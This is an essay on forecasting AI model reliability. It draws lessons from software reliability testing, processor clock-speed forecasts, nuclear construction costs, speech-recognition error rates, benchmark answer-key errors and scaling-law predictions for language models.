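Language models are easier to test than flight computers in one respect, because a developer can put 300,000 short questions to a model in parallel. Butler and Finelli's flight computer handles ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight, but they accept that testers could establish very high reliability for a system that receives few inputs in use and runs quickly in tests. Someone or something has to grade the language model's answers, though, and a few mistakes in the answer key would keep the test from confirming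 99.999% reliability.

### Evidence from the design

Engineers know something about a new system before they test it. They know how its developers built it, and they may have proved that parts of it are correct. In a Bayesian analysis, this knowledge can stand in for trials. If it is worth 2,000 failure-free trials, then 995 more are enough to support a claim of 99.9% reliability. But the figure of 2,000 is hard to justify. Littlewood found surprisingly little data on how reliable programs turn out to be under a given development process, and even good data would only give the average reliability of such programs.

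The protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England was originally meant to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating this with 99% confidence requires about 46,000 trials without a failure. Engineers ran a test of that size, as well as an unusually large automated analysis of the code. But the trials were not statistically representative of real demands, and the analysis could not handle some of the more complex code. Experts agreed that the evidence as a whole supported a rate of one failure in 1,000 demands, ten times the original target rate. When they re-examined the safety of the whole plant, they found that this was enough.

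A suitable design can justify a stronger claim about reliability. For example, a complex main system might fail once in 10,000 demands and have a backup so simple that engineers are 99% sure it contains no faults. If the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup has a fault, the pair will fail at most once in a million demands on average. Testing the pair as a whole could hardly establish such a low rate, but the claims about the main system and the backup are each modest enough to support separately. An AI developer might be able to claim similar confidence in a simple program that checks a model's actions before they take effect, though hardly in the model itself.

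Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so in every case is unlikely to be practical. Littlewood notes that recent civil aircraft have proved as safe as engineers claimed before the planes entered service, but equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket. Strigini (2025) warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the expensive analyses behind claims of very low accident probabilities are often wrong.

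### When each version is retrained

Reliability growth models fit AI generations only partly. Programmers correct a fault in a conventional program by changing only part of the code, so the number of faults usually falls. Training a new generation of an AI model can change its behaviour everywhere. It may remove thousands of known failures at once, but it may also bring back old ones or create new ones, so the Goel-Okumoto model's assumption of a fixed stock of faults doesn't hold. Language models are also inconsistent between runs, so testers can't always tell whether a failure has gone.

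Even for conventional software, Littlewood expects a trend to continue only if the debugging process stays the same. A new team or new functions can disrupt the trend. The National Research Council says a system can seem to become less reliable when developers add functions during testing, because the new parts may cause more failures than the fixes prevent. New generations of AI models also usually add functions.

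A single bad correction can do unlimited damage to a program's reliability, and this can't be predicted from the program's earlier record. Littlewood's conservative solution for critical software is to treat the program as new after every correction and count only the trials since then. By that standard, a new AI generation starts with no failure-free trials, however well its predecessor did. This is sensible for a safety claim but too strict for a forecast, which needs only a likely value and an interval. Past generations are still evidence of how much retraining tends to improve a model, but there is less reason to expect a steady trend than in debugging, where each successful correction removes a known cause of failure.

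*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts this kind of assessment to AI. It defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failing, under a stated operational profile, which is the mix of tasks that users bring. Suppose a model fails on 2% of coding tasks and 10% of legal ones. If 90% of a user's tasks are coding and the rest are legal, the overall failure rate is 2.8%, and the chance of 20 tasks in a row without failure is 57%. If the tasks are split evenly, the failure rate is 6% and the chance is 29%. As with the turret data, reweighting the test results can't reveal failures that no test question provokes.

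The method groups tasks into domains, so results on Python tasks also inform the estimate for other programming languages, but not the one for legal work. To handle disagreement about earlier evidence, the researchers use a range of starting assumptions and report the resulting range of conclusions. In a simplified example, a model passes 100 trials without failing. An assessor who gives earlier evidence no weight would put the expected failure rate at about 1%, while one who considers it equivalent to another 100 failure-free trials would put it at about 0.5%. The previous generation's record could serve as the earlier evidence, and the range would show how much the estimate depends on trusting that record.

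Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit the method to tasks that each start in a new chat, with no memory of earlier ones. This assumption fails for an agent working through a long task, because an early mistake can cause later ones. Simply multiplying success rates is then no longer valid.

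## Processor speeds and nuclear construction costs: two trends that broke

A trend in reliability, like one in speed or cost, should continue only while the process behind it stays the same. Forecasts that processor clock speeds would keep rising proved badly wrong when speeds levelled off in about 2004, after decades of rapid growth. Planners expected nuclear reactors to become cheaper to build with experience, but in the United States and France they became several times more expensive.

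### Faster chips without more heat

Clock speed is the number of basic steps a processor takes per second. The clock speed of Intel's PC processors rose from 5 MHz in 1979 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, a more than 750-fold increase, according to Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*.

The theory behind this growth dates from 1974, when Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor. If they reduce all its dimensions and voltages by a factor κ, which was typically 1.4, then κ² as many transistors fit on the same area, and each can switch κ times as fast. The energy per switch is proportional to the capacitance (the charge stored per volt), which falls by κ, and to the square of the voltage, which falls by κ². The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and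 Implications* (2012) multiplies these together to get the heat per unit area:

transistors per area × capacitance × clock speed × voltage² = κ² × (1/κ) × κ × (1/κ²) = 1

Each new generation of chips could therefore have twice as many transistors and run 40% faster without getting any hotter. This is called Dennard scaling. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) points out that without it, adding transistors would eventually have melted the chip.

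Designers wanted clock speeds to rise by more than 40% per generation, and Horowitz, Alon and colleagues found in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that speeds roughly doubled each time. Much of the extra speed came from dividing each instruction into more, shorter stages. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues reported in *CPU DB* that Intel's 386 processor of 1985 had two stages and a late Pentium 4 had more than 30. They estimated that faster transistors alone would have brought clock speeds to only about 500 MHz. The extra speed required more power, and heat per unit area rose more than 30-fold between 1985 and 2005.

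### The 10 GHz forecast

Intel's early forecasts were too low. In *The Future of Microprocessors*, Yu (1996), who was in charge of Intel's microprocessor products, compared the company's 1989 predictions with the outcome and made new ones for 2000 and 2006. According to AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*, the Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 GHz by the end of 2000. This was six times the speed Intel had predicted in 1989.

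The next forecasts were much bolder. In December 2000 Intel expected to build 10 GHz processors within five to ten years, according to *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race* (Bekker, 2000). Six months later, Intel (2001) announced transistors that would allow speeds approaching 20 GHz in about 2007. Gelsinger (2001), a senior Intel executive, predicted 20 to 30 GHz for 2010 in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*. He had found that clock speeds were doubling almost every two years. Five doublings from 1 GHz make 32 GHz, so the top of his range was close to a plain extrapolation.

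| Forecast made in | For | Forecast | Intel's fastest chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 1996 | 150 MHz | 200 MHz |
| 1989 | 2000 | 250 MHz | 1.5 GHz |
| 1996 | 2000 | 900 MHz | 1.5 GHz |
| 1996 | 2006 | 4 GHz | just under 4 GHz |
| 2000 | 2005–2010 | 10 GHz | just under 4 GHz |
| 2001 | 2010 | 20–30 GHz | just under 4 GHz |

In October 2004 Intel cancelled its 4 GHz Pentium 4 and turned to chips with two processors, or cores. The Register (2004) still predicted that Intel would probably pass 4 GHz in 2006, but clock speeds stalled across the industry, as the National Research Council's *A History of Computer Performance* (2011) shows.

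Yu's forecast for 2006 was nearly right, but only because two errors cancelled out. Speeds first grew much faster than Yu expected and then stopped growing. The method would look excellent if judged on that year alone.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

Dennard scaling works only if the voltage keeps falling. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, but some current leaks through even below it. The amount of leakage depends on the threshold and the temperature, and shrinking a transistor doesn't lower its temperature. According to Horowitz and colleagues, lowering the threshold by about 80 millivolts increases the leakage tenfold. If designers lower the supply voltage but not the threshold, the transistor becomes slower.

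From the 130-nanometre generation of about 2001, supply voltages therefore fell slowly, if at all. With a constant voltage, the last factor in the formula is 1 instead of 1/κ², so the heat per unit area doubles with each generation. Even at a constant clock speed, the heat per unit area rises by 40%. Designers could no longer raise clock speeds without producing too much heat, so they used the additional transistors for more cores.

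Transistor counts kept growing. Gelsinger's 2001 paper also predicted a billion transistors per chip by 2010, which was, if anything, too low. The 386 had about 250,000 transistors, and Danowitz and colleagues found a 16,000-fold increase over the next 25 years, which implies about four billion on the largest chips. Processors also kept getting faster at running programs, though more slowly than before. Their benchmark performance had improved by more than 50% a year until about 2004, and *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (The Shape of Code, 2025) found that results were still improving between 2017 and 2024. Smaller transistors had driven the growth in transistor counts, program performance and clock speed, but only clock speed stopped rising.

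### Was there a warning?

Clock speeds grew faster than forecast right up to 2001, so the data showed almost no sign that the trend would break. They had flattened once before, in the mid-1980s, but growth resumed after the industry switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that used about a tenth of the power. Someone who knew this history had some reason to expect growth to recover again.

The causes of the speed trend were a better guide than the trend itself. Dennard had already noted in 1974 that not all the voltages could keep falling. Yu listed power among the areas that needed a breakthrough. Gelsinger extrapolated power consumption as well as speed and called the result "prohibitively large for any practical application", but the same paper ended with the forecast of 20 to 30 GHz. Gelsinger told the conference that nobody knew how to cool a 5,000-watt chip, according to The Register's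 *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001). In another press release that November, Intel (2001) named power and heat as the biggest issues of the decade.

Intel had identified the heat problem three years before it cancelled the 4 GHz chip. Its engineers could not know whether someone would find a way around it, as the industry had with CMOS in the 1980s. Gelsinger's paper recommended putting several processors on one chip, which the industry later did. Anyone who plotted heat per unit area next to clock speed could have seen that clock speeds needed a new invention to keep rising, though not exactly when the rise would stop without one.

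### Reactors that became more expensive

France should have been an ideal place for nuclear costs to fall. It built 58 reactors of one basic type between 1971 and 1999. A single state-owned utility, EDF, ordered them in large series and managed their construction. Michel Boiteux, who ran EDF, recalled that engineers who thought of an improvement had to save it for the next series. The planners expected larger reactors to bring further savings.

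*An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) found that costs had risen instead. A kilowatt of capacity cost about 4,200 francs in 1974, 7,000 in 1984 and 10,000 in 1990, all in 1998 francs. The last four reactors, of the new French N4 design, cost about 14,500 francs per kilowatt, roughly 3.5 times as much as the first ones. Grubler had no costs for individual reactors and inferred these figures from yearly spending and construction dates. Depending on the assumptions, the increase ranges from threefold to 4.2-fold. The published version, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), calls the rise in costs "negative learning by doing".

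Costs in the United States rose even more. Koomey and Hultman (2007), in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, calculated the cost of producing electricity at 99 reactors and argued that projections far from the historical median needed more justification. Grubler plotted the construction costs of the US reactors next to those of the French ones. The most expensive US reactor to start up in 1989 cost $13,807 per kilowatt in 1994 dollars, including interest.

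### The dispute over nuclear learning

In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) objected that the main studies covered only two countries and 26% of the reactors built worldwide between 1960 and 2010. They collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs fell throughout in South Korea and rose only mildly in France, according to *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank behind the study. US costs fell for more than a decade before starting to rise in the 1970s. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

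Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) rejected the analysis in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, partly because it used overnight costs, which leave out interest, as if the reactor were built overnight. Interest adds more to the cost the longer construction takes, and the average construction time in France doubled from 63 months for the first series to 126 for the N4. If the builder spends evenly and pays 5% interest, interest adds about 14% to the cost of a reactor built in 63 months and 32% to the cost of one built in 126. Overnight costs would therefore understate the French increase by about 15%, which is much too little to hide a threefold rise.

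Koomey and colleagues also accused the study of ignoring problems with the French data. The data are uncertain. According to a note to *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (2025), published estimates for Flamanville 3, a French reactor begun in 2007, ranged from about $4,000 to $8,600 per kilowatt during construction. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* later used better data, published by France's national auditors in 2012, and found that earlier studies had overestimated the increase.

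The most important objection for a forecaster is that Lovering and colleagues included experimental and demonstration reactors. Prototypes are usually expensive, so costs can fall between the prototypes and the first commercial reactors without commercial reactors getting any cheaper. If much of the early US decline came from this drop, there was never much of a learning trend to extrapolate.

Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) answered their critics in *Apples and oranges*, accusing them of confusing rising costs with costs that exceed the original estimate. They are right that these are different, since each reactor could cost twice its estimate and still be cheaper than the one before.

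South Korea is a strong counterexample to the idea that reactors always become more expensive with experience. The French record may explain why countries differ. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* found that costs fell with experience for reactors of the same size and type, but that larger reactors cost more. This fits Grubler's explanation that ÉDF lost the benefits of standardisation by moving to larger reactors, replacing parts of the original American design with French ones and finally introducing the N4. Grubler attributed only a small part of the cost increase to improved safety.

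### What the cost series showed

French nuclear construction costs rose by about 5% a year from 1974 to 1984. Continuing that trend gives about 9,500 francs per kilowatt for 1990 and 12,300 for the mid-1990s. The actual figures were 10,000 and 14,500. Planners could have foreseen the continued rise from the earlier costs, but they mistakenly expected larger reactors to reverse the trend.

Outsiders could not have made this forecast, because the government did not publish the costs until 2000. EDF had them, and its forecasts improved as it built more reactors. In 1976 it expected a cost below 6,500 francs for 1985, but in 1978 it raised this to 7,800, almost exactly Grubler's estimate of the actual cost. By the 1990s, official projections no longer reflected the rising costs, although insiders must have known about the N4's overruns.

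The US series is harder to judge because it did change direction. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) covers seven countries and dates the change from rapidly falling to rapidly rising costs to the late 1960s and 1970s. Someone extrapolating in the mid-1960s would have seen only falling costs. The rise began years before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, so the accident, though often blamed, cannot have started it. Costs did rise sharply for reactors under construction at the time of the accident, as AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* shows.

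### Flattening and reversal

Clock speeds flattened after 2004, so a forecast of no change from that year's 3.8 GHz would have been about right for 2010, while continued doubling would have given 30 GHz. When a trend reverses, as it did for US nuclear costs, even a no-change forecast is too optimistic. It is also too optimistic when costs have been rising all along, as in France, where assuming no change from 1984 would have given less than half the cost of the N4 reactors.

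Adding a floor to a falling error rate, or a ceiling to a rising speed, lets the curve flatten but not reverse. A forecaster worried about a reversal therefore needs an interval that includes values worse than the latest one.

The two trends also broke for different reasons. Processor speeds hit a physical limit, which usually stops progress without undoing it, because a manufacturer can keep making chips at the speed it has already reached. French construction costs rose mainly when EDF gave up a design it knew how to build. Retraining an AI model can also undo earlier gains, as some rises in hallucination rates show. A hospital that expects its next model to be at least as reliable as its current one is therefore ignoring the possibility that the trend reverses, even though it has allowed for the trend to flatten.

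## Speech recognition: an error rate that stalled and then fell again

The error rate of speech recognition levelled off in the 2000s, but a new method brought it down again a few years later. Processor clock speeds also flattened, after 2004, and never returned to their old growth. A forecaster who sees a plateau has to judge whether it is temporary or lasting.

The word error rate is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in a human transcript of the same speech. It can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. NIST (2000), the US standards institute, tested several systems on recorded telephone calls in March 2000. Cambridge University's system got 15.2% of the words wrong, left out 7.7% and added 2.5%, for a word error rate of 25.4%.

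Some of the calls were Switchboard calls, in which strangers discuss a set topic. The rest were CallHome calls, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. These are harder to transcribe.

### From 43% to 5%

In the first full evaluation on Switchboard, in April 1995, the best system had an error rate of 43%, according to ISIP, a speech research institute. In autumn 1997 the lowest overall error rate on Switchboard and CallHome calls was 44.9%. By March 2000 the lowest was 25.4%, achieved by Cambridge.

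Much of this last drop probably came from an easier test. Dragon, a speech software company, entered its 1998 system in the 2000 evaluation and had an error rate of 30.0%. In 1997 its system's error rate had been 48.9%. Either Dragon cut its error rate by almost 40% in a year, or the 2000 calls were easier. On the same calls, Cambridge's system made only 15% fewer errors than Dragon's 1998 system.

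The plateau that followed is partly a gap in the data. According to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, NIST last tested telephone speech in autumn 2004, and its evaluations from 2005 to 2009 covered only meetings. *Man vs. Machine in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Saon, 2017) charts progress on Switchboard but shows no system between one from the 2004 evaluation and the first deep neural network.

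Most earlier systems used Gaussian mixture models, which describe each speech sound as a blend of bell curves. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) replaced these with a deep neural network. This cut the error rate on phone calls from NIST's 2003 evaluation by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. Both systems processed the audio only once and did not adapt to individual speakers. More elaborate versions of the old method would have done better than 27.4%, since adapting to the speaker had cut the best error rate from 50% to 43% in 1995.

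Researchers kept using the calls from the 2000 evaluation, so results 17 years apart can be compared. The last column is the average of the two parts, weighted by word count.

| System | Switchboard | CallHome | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 2000 | | | 25.4% |
| IBM, 2015 | 8.0% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| IBM, 2016 | 6.6% | 12.2% | 9.4% |
| Microsoft, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 8.4% |
| IBM, early 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% | 7.9% |
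| IBM, late 2017 | 5.1% | 9.9% | 7.5% |

The combined error rate fell by about 5% a year from 2000 to 2015 and by about 15% a year from 2015 to 2017.

### The human error rate

In 2016 Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity in transcribing conversational speech. For years, researchers had put the human error rate on this task at about 4%. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced that figure to a "personal communication" and measured the rate themselves. They added the test recordings, without comment, to a weekly batch of work for professional transcribers. The transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, slightly above the system's 5.8% and 11.0%. The Switchboard part of the test has about 21,400 words, so the difference there was about 21 words.

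Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM (2017) measured human error again, more carefully, in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. Three transcribers listened to each recording several times, and a fourth checked their work. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, so the researchers concluded that machines had not reached human parity. Microsoft later acknowledged the 5.1% figure.

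Both measurements can be right, since one describes ordinary professional work and the other careful work. IBM made human performance look slightly better by using the best of its three transcribers as the benchmark. After checking, the three averaged error rates of 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome. By late 2017, the error rate of IBM's system was slightly below this average on Switchboard but still a third higher on CallHome.

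Switchboard results also overstated how accurate the systems were. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the test also appear in the training data, and that the models were very good at memorising speech patterns. They considered their system's average error rate of 8% over six test sets more realistic than its 5.5% on Switchboard.

Speech recognition systems had long made more errors in use than in tests. In a talk in 2000, ISIP put error rates in the field at two to four times those in evaluations. Two decades later, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (*WER we are and WER we think we are*, 2020) were sceptical of the very low error rates that developers reported for conversational speech. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (*How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, 2021) wrote that even systems with impressive benchmark results generalised poorly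 to other uses. A forecast of the Switchboard error rate therefore could not be taken as a forecast of how often a dictation program would get its user's words wrong.

### The S-curve and its ceiling

Someone who sees progress slow down may want to fit an S-curve to find out where it will end. The usual choice is the logistic function:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets how fast *y* grows, and *t₀* is the midpoint, when *y* has reached half the ceiling and is growing fastest. For an error rate, one can turn the curve upside down so the ceiling becomes a floor. If *L* is 100%, the curve becomes a straight line when *y* is plotted in log-odds. Any other ceiling has to be estimated from the data or set using outside knowledge.

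The data provide little evidence about the ceiling while growth is still speeding up. Suppose a system completes 1% of a set of tasks in year 0 and improves each year. The table shows two logistic curves, one with a ceiling of 100% and the other with a ceiling of 40%.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 100% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 20.6% | 56.7% | 86.9% |
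| Ceiling of 40% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 17.1% | 32.0% | 38.2% |

The first five values of the two curves are the same to one decimal place. The curve with the lower ceiling has a higher *k* (0.42 versus 0.41) and reaches its midpoint in year 8.7 versus 11.3. Even in year 6, the curves are only 0.6 points apart, well within the sampling error of a test with 1,000 tasks. Ten years later, one system completes more than twice as many tasks as the other.

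The reason is in the formula. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve is almost the same as

y(t) ≈ L e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt)

This is exponential growth. The ceiling and the midpoint appear only in the product L e^(−kt₀), so a lower ceiling with an earlier midpoint fits just as well. The data begin to distinguish between these fits only when growth slows.

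An S-curve can also mislead because the slowdown may not be the last one. Sood and Tellis (2005) found that technologies often progress in irregular steps rather than along a single S-curve. Performance can barely change for a long time and then jump. Speech recognition roughly followed this pattern, with slow progress in the 2000s and a large drop in the error rate when deep networks arrived. An S-curve fitted before the drop would at best have estimated the limit of the older method.

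Jumps also make it harder to set a prediction interval. An interval based on volatility in the quiet years will be too narrow for the year of a jump, while one based on a few changes that happen to include a jump will be too wide for most other years.

### Why an error rate stops falling

An error rate can level off because the method has reached its limit, because the test contains mistakes, or because some of the answers are impossible to know. These causes look alike on a chart but lead to different forecasts.

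If the method is exhausted, a better one can restart progress, as happened in 2011. This would have been hard to predict, even though the ideas were not new. Xiong and colleagues note that researchers had known the basic structures of their neural networks long before these became the best models for speech. Someone in 2005 could have listed neural networks among the possible successors, but could not have worked out from that list when one would take over.

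If a test's answer key contains mistakes, even a perfect model will be marked wrong on some questions. Suppose that 5% of the answers in the key are wrong and that the grader always marks the true answer to those questions as an error. If a model series' real error rate halves each generation, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, its measured rates will be 14.5%, 9.8%, 7.4% and 6.2%. Progress seems to be running out, although the real error rate is still halving.

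Such mistakes are common. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues checked parts of 15 popular tests on which models already scored highly. Scores on such tests often level off at around 90–95%, and developers then tend to blame the remaining errors on the test. For most of the 15 tests, more than half of the models' apparent failures did come from faulty questions or answer keys.

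But some of the errors were real failures. After the researchers removed or corrected the faulty questions, most of the tests still had no model with a perfect score. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. A developer who assumed that the last 5% was all noise would have missed these failures.

A model's error rate can also fall below the share of faulty questions in a test. Vendrow and colleagues found this on four of the tests, including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when they compared the share of faulty questions with the error rates reported for leading models. This can happen because a model may read an ambiguous question as its author did, or may have seen the test's wrong answer in training.

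Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts this floor far too high and seems to have mistaken a count for a percentage. It states that 42% of the questions in GSM8K are invalid, but leading models already scored about 95% on the test, which would hardly be possible if that were true. The figure comes from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which used patterns in the answers of many models to find suspicious questions. Experts then checked only the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine tests. In the worst case, 42 of the 50 (84%) were invalid. The summary by Stanford AI Lab confirms that the labels on the study's chart are numbers of questions.

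Truong and colleagues, citing Vendrow and colleagues, give a rate of about 5% for GSM8K as a whole, but the annotations they used mark 88 of 997 questions as invalid, or about 9%. Either figure could explain why scores stopped rising at around 95%, but neither would make 42% of the test unusable.

Grading software can also keep the measured error rate from falling below a certain level. In one setup, it accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". When Truong and colleagues examined the first 100 GSM8K questions in that setup, about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of such grading problems. A new model that formats its answers differently could therefore have a higher error rate without being worse at maths. After Vendrow and colleagues' corrections, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second place on GSM8K.

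The remaining cause is uncertainty in the task itself. If a word is too unclear for anyone to make out, no better model or transcriber can identify it reliably. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which extremely careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%. More care can remove about half of the disagreement. The rest may be a mixture of mistakes and real ambiguity.

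Disagreement between human transcribers gives a rough floor for the error rate on such a test. If two careful transcribers differ on 4.2% of words, and they make equally many errors but on different words, each is wrong about 2% of the time. A perfect system would then have a measured error rate of about 2% against either transcript. The human error rate of 5.1% is not a floor, and other researchers have since reported a rate of 4.3% on Switchboard.

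Mistakes in the training data matter much less than mistakes in the test. People had transcribed most of Microsoft's training data quickly, with the 9.6% disagreement rate, yet the system's error rate was 5.8%. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, unlike consistent ones. Xiong and colleagues suspect that inconsistent rules for transcribing "uh" and "uh-huh" explain the system's most common error, which it made 29 times on Switchboard, compared with four times for the human transcribers.

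A forecaster can check for two of the three causes. Rechecking a sample of the model's failures shows how many come from errors in the test, and asking several experts the same questions independently shows how often they disagree. There is no similar check for an exhausted method. If the failures are real and experts agree on the answers, improvement is possible in principle, but these checks don't show when someone will find a better method.

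### Forecasts from 2005 and 2012

A forecaster in 2005 who extended the fall from 44.9% in 1997 to 25.4% in 2000 would have expected a combined error rate below 1% by 2015. The actual rate was 11.1%. Most of this miss came from treating two different tests as one series. Dragon's 1998 system is a fairer starting point because it was scored on the same test as Cambridge's. Extending the fall from 30.0% in 1998 to 25.4% in 2000 gives 7.3% for 2015, still too low but much closer.

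In 2005, the forecaster could also have made the opposite mistake and treated the slowdown as the end of an S-curve. If the forecaster had assumed that the error rate on the 2000 calls would stay near 25%, the forecast for 2015 would have been more than twice the actual rate. The old method had reached its limit, but a different method could still reduce the error rate.

The latest result in 2012 was a drop in the error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%. A forecaster who expected another plateau after this drop would have predicted about 18% for 2017. One who expected a similar percentage cut every year would have predicted less than 2%. In 2017, IBM's system had an error rate of about 8% on the 2003 evaluation, which includes the calls that Seide and colleagues used. Both forecasts would have been far off, although the comparison is not exact because the full evaluation also contains other calls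 and IBM combined several models.

Fitting an S-curve would not have helped forecasters much in 2012. The old method's error rates contained no information about the lowest error deep networks could reach, and the one or two results for the new method were too few to fit a curve.

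## Predicting a language model from smaller ones

Unlike the speech researchers of 2012, a language model developer can produce more data points by training a series of small models in the same way it plans to train the large one. Forecasts made this way are very accurate for the training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. They are less accurate for the tasks people use models for, and some early trends in truthfulness later reversed.

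### Loss and the GPT-4 forecast

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The most widely used formula relates the loss to the number of parameters *N* (the adjustable numbers in the model) and the number of training tokens *D*:

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

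*E* is a floor on the loss that remains however large the model gets, because text is partly unpredictable. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, cites estimates of 0.348 for α and 0.366 for β. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*. If a developer balances *N* and *D* as well as possible, the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.18. Ten times as much compute then removes about a third of that loss, and halving it takes nearly 50 times as much compute.

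The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after training began, it used this curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate.

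OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) over a group of problems fell roughly as a power of compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

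This exception matters for reliability because −log(pass rate) is almost equal to the failure rate when a model nearly always succeeds. At 98% success, for example, it is 0.0202, and the failure rate is 0.02. The easiest problems therefore come closest to testing whether the method can forecast a low failure rate, and its main miss was on those problems. Averaging the logarithms of pass rates also gives a different result from averaging the pass rates themselves. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, its average pass rate is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%.

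Long extrapolations also depend on the floor, which is hard to estimate from small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the loss of one with 268 million. The prediction worked when they first tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size. With only four combinations, they could see no power law. Curves fitted to separate samples of well-tuned runs agreed near the data but had very different floors. The floor in the earlier example with three error rates was just as sensitive to small changes.

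### From loss to task scores

A steady fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in a task score. If a task takes ten steps and the model must get them all right, success rates of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% per step give 11%, 35%, 60% and 90% on the whole task. A forecaster who knows the number of steps can still predict the rise.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that a model gives to the wrong choices. Under the usual scoring method, a model gets a question right if it gives the correct choice a higher probability than any other choice. The correct choice can therefore become steadily more probable as models get larger while the score falls and then rises, because the probabilities of the wrong choices change too.

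| Model | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct choice | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong choice | 5% | 25% | 35% | 30% |
| Score | right | wrong | wrong | right |

Such irregularities are common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), which had related loss to the average score over many tasks. Individually, only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement in scores as the loss fell. On the others, scores fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied a lot or showed no trend. An average over many tasks is easier to forecast because some of these irregularities cancel out, but a hospital needs to know how well a model will do the hospital's own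 tasks.

Some of the irregularity came from the experiments rather than the tasks. Lourie and colleagues compared the results on ten of the tasks with those from another set of models and found that three had clearly different trends. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one set and rose steadily in the other. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second set because those models' losses were too similar to reveal one. Three successive generations of a commercial model could also be too similar to reveal a trend.

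The 46 tasks did not include any in which the model writes out a solution. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested the forecasting of such tasks on Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They gave the models 128 school maths problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems, and fitted a version of OpenAI's formula with a floor:

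−log(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀/Cᵅ

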